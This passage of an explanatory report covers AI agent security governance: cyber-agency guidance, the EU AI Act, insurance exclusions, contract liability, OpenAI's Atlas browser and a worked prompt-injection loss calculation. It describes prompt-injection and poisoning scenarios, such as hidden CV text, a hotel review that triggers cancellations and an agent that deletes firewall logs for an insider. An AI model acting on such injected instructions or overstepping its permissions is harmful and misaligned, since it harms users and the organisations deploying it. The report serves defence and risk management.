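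In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has write access to almost everything. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who can mislead the agent about an action can also mislead it about whether it needs approval.

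The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, starting with little access and expanding it as the organisation gains experience. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but a few months without an attack is weak evidence that an agent is secure, because attacks may be too rare to occur in that time.

The agencies' guidance isn't law, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's alert, tells organisations to anticipate rising compliance expectations and keep records of how they reduced their risks. After an incident, a company that gave its agent unlimited access may struggle to explain why it ignored published advice from five governments' security experts.

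### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, 2026).

Article 15 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be resilient when outsiders try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack on AI:

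- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a ready-made component that the provider uses in training
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality

A provider can comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act even though no complete defence exists. The article requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, and preventing attacks is only one of their purposes. Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that some risk will remain.

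A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could deal with poisoning by recording where its training data came from, checking the data for suspicious examples and keeping an earlier version of the model to fall back on. It could deal with adversarial examples by testing the model with altered CVs, watching for unusual scores in use and letting recruiters overrule the ranking. An applicant could still fool the model despite these steps, but a company that had taken none of them would find it very hard to argue that its measures were appropriate.

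Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but its general duty of resilience very probably covers hidden text in a CV that makes the model approve the applicant, because that text is an outsider's attempt to change the system's output. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant usually isn't one.

It is less clear what "appropriate" means in practice, because the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. If altered CVs fool a ranking tool 2% of the time, a regulator could accept the tool or object to it, depending on how comparable products perform and how many applicants it affects.

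The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, giving companies more time to prepare. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the CV software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

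### Transferring the cost

A business normally has general liability insurance, which pays if the business injures someone, damages their property or, for example, libels them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

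Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong instructions for a ladder, and the customer falls. If the shop's general liability policy excludes generative AI, the insurer can refuse to pay, whether the chatbot simply made an error or someone had poisoned its documents. The exclusion covers a lot of software. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes its definition of generative AI, which includes any model that learns from data and can create "content or responses".

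The exclusions amend general liability policies, so they matter less for the attacks that worry most companies. If a prompt injection leads to stolen money or leaked email, the company would usually claim on a cyber or crime policy. Companies still need to check those policies, because an insurer can add its own AI exclusion to them.

It is too early to know how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the new forms, but an insurer with permission doesn't have to use them. According to Insurance News, the 2026 policy renewals should provide the first real indication.

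The law firm Fenwick compares the change to the history of cyber insurance. At first, ordinary policies didn't mention hacking, and it was unclear whether they covered it. Insurers then excluded it and later sold separate cyber policies. If AI insurance follows the same path, companies will be able to buy separate cover, and insurers may charge less when a customer's agents have fewer permissions. But insurers need records of past losses to set sensible prices, and there are few for prompt injection.

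Contracts can also transfer the cost. A customer can ask a software supplier to pay for losses that the supplier's agent causes, but the supplier will usually try to limit what it owes. For example, a travel firm might pay $60,000 a year for a booking assistant under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If hidden text in a hotel review makes the assistant cancel bookings at a cost of $500,000, the firm can recover at most $60,000 from the supplier, which leaves it with a loss of at least $440,000.

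Even that may be optimistic, since the supplier could argue that the travel firm caused the loss by letting the assistant cancel bookings without approval. The supplier may also have built the assistant on another company's model, under a contract with its own limits. Firms can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance who must test the agent, who sets its permissions and who keeps the logs.

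Neither insurance nor a contract prevents the attack. They can pay for a lost booking, but they can't make leaked medical records private again.

### Accepting the risk in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched its AI browser, Atlas, in October 2025, according to Forcepoint's *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*. In December, while offering Atlas to the public, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It compared the problem to scams against people, which also continue despite efforts to stop them.

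OpenAI accepts the risk but tries to reduce it, and it rapidly updates the agent when it finds new attacks in its own testing. Protection also depends partly on the user, and OpenAI recommends three precautions.

The first is to use the agent in logged-out mode when the task doesn't require an account. If a user asks a logged-out agent to compare printer prices, a malicious page might trick it into recommending a bad printer. The page couldn't make the agent read the user's email, because the agent isn't signed in to the mailbox.

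OpenAI also tells users to check confirmation requests carefully. The agent is designed to ask before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. These requests can stop an attack only if the user notices that something is wrong.

Users should give specific instructions and avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". In tests by Ma and colleagues, vague requests made adaptive attacks about three times as likely to work.

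OpenAI's comparison with scams is reasonable. People still use email although criminals use it to deceive them, and a browser agent may be worth some risk too. But whoever accepts the risk may not be the one harmed. OpenAI decided to release the browser, but a user whose tax documents leak suffers most of the harm. If an employee uses Atlas at work, the employer may be harmed without having agreed to anything. The six cyber agencies therefore want organisations to state in their policies who owns the risk of each agent.

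Users also have little information to base a decision on. OpenAI's December account of Atlas included no attack success rate. Its later results for GPT-5.6 don't include a rate for the browser either, because they are for the model without the product's safeguards.

### A worked decision

An invented example shows how a company might decide whether to let its email assistant send mail outside the company. The assistant receives 200 emails a year that attempt prompt injection. If it can send mail outside, a successful attack costs $500,000 on average, because private documents leak. If it can't, a successful attack costs $20,000, mostly for deleted messages and staff time.

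The company doesn't know how often the attacks will work. A success rate of 0.2% would match Anthropic's result for a single attempt against Opus 5, while 10% would be slightly higher than the rate contestants achieved against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The expected yearly loss is the number of hostile emails per year multiplied by the success rate and the average cost of a successful attack.

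| | 0.2% of attacks succeed | 10% of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 0.4 | 20 |
| Expected loss if the assistant can send mail outside | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Expected loss if it can't | $8,000 | $400,000 |

In this example, a better model cuts the expected loss by a factor of 50 and blocking outgoing mail cuts it by a factor of 25, but the company can be much surer of the second reduction. Ordinary code can block outgoing mail whatever the attacker writes, whereas how often attacks succeed against the model depends on attackers the company has never encountered.

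Suppose that letting the assistant send mail saves the company $300,000 a year in staff time. The feature is worth keeping if attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, which adds $192,000 to the expected loss, but not if they succeed 10% of the time, which adds $9.6 million. The break-even rate is about 0.31%, close enough to 0.2% that a small measurement error could change the decision. To measure a rate of 0.2% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need nearly 8,000 test attacks, and they would have to resemble the ones real attackers will use.

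A three-month trial wouldn't settle the matter, because the assistant would receive only about 50 hostile emails. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, there would be about a 90% chance that none succeeded. If the rate were 2%, which would mean an expected loss of $2 million a year, there would still be about a 36% chance that none succeeded.

The losses would also vary widely from year to year. At 0.2%, the company would have no successful attack in about two years out of three, and would lose $500,000 or more in each of the other years. A large bank could absorb that, but a small firm might go bankrupt, so it has a good reason to give up outside mail or buy insurance even if the feature saves money on average. An insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge more than $200,000 a year for full cover, which would use up most of the $300,000 saving.

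The $10 million figure is probably too high unless the company doesn't notice the leaks, because a company that noticed one or two such losses would switch the assistant off. Good monitoring is therefore very valuable when attacks often succeed, but less valuable when they almost never do.

As a compromise, a cautious company could let the assistant send mail freely to colleagues and regular customers and have a person approve everything else. The expected loss would then lie between the two rows of the table, depending on how carefully that person reads the messages.

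### How little is known about whether the guidance works

The six cyber agencies make more than 100 recommendations but give no figures for how much any of them reduces attacks. They acknowledge that results from current tests of agent security may change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. They write that this makes it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

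The evidence behind the recommendations is also uneven. The agencies recommend both prompt injection filters and strict limits on permissions. Adaptive attackers have bypassed many filters, whereas permission limits that ordinary code enforces still hold when the model makes a mistake. Human approval is one of the most common protections in products, but there is little evidence on how often a busy employee would catch a bad request. An organisation with a small budget can't tell from the agencies' list which measures to adopt first.

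There seems to be no published comparison of organisations that follow this guidance with similar ones that don't. IBM's figures on access controls come closest, but they cover only organisations that had already had a breach. If 1% of organisations that don't follow the guidance had a serious AI incident each year, and following it cut that to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 organisations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference in one year. The organisations would also have to notice their incidents and report them honestly.

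Until better evidence exists, the agencies advise organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containing and reversing any damage over efficiency.
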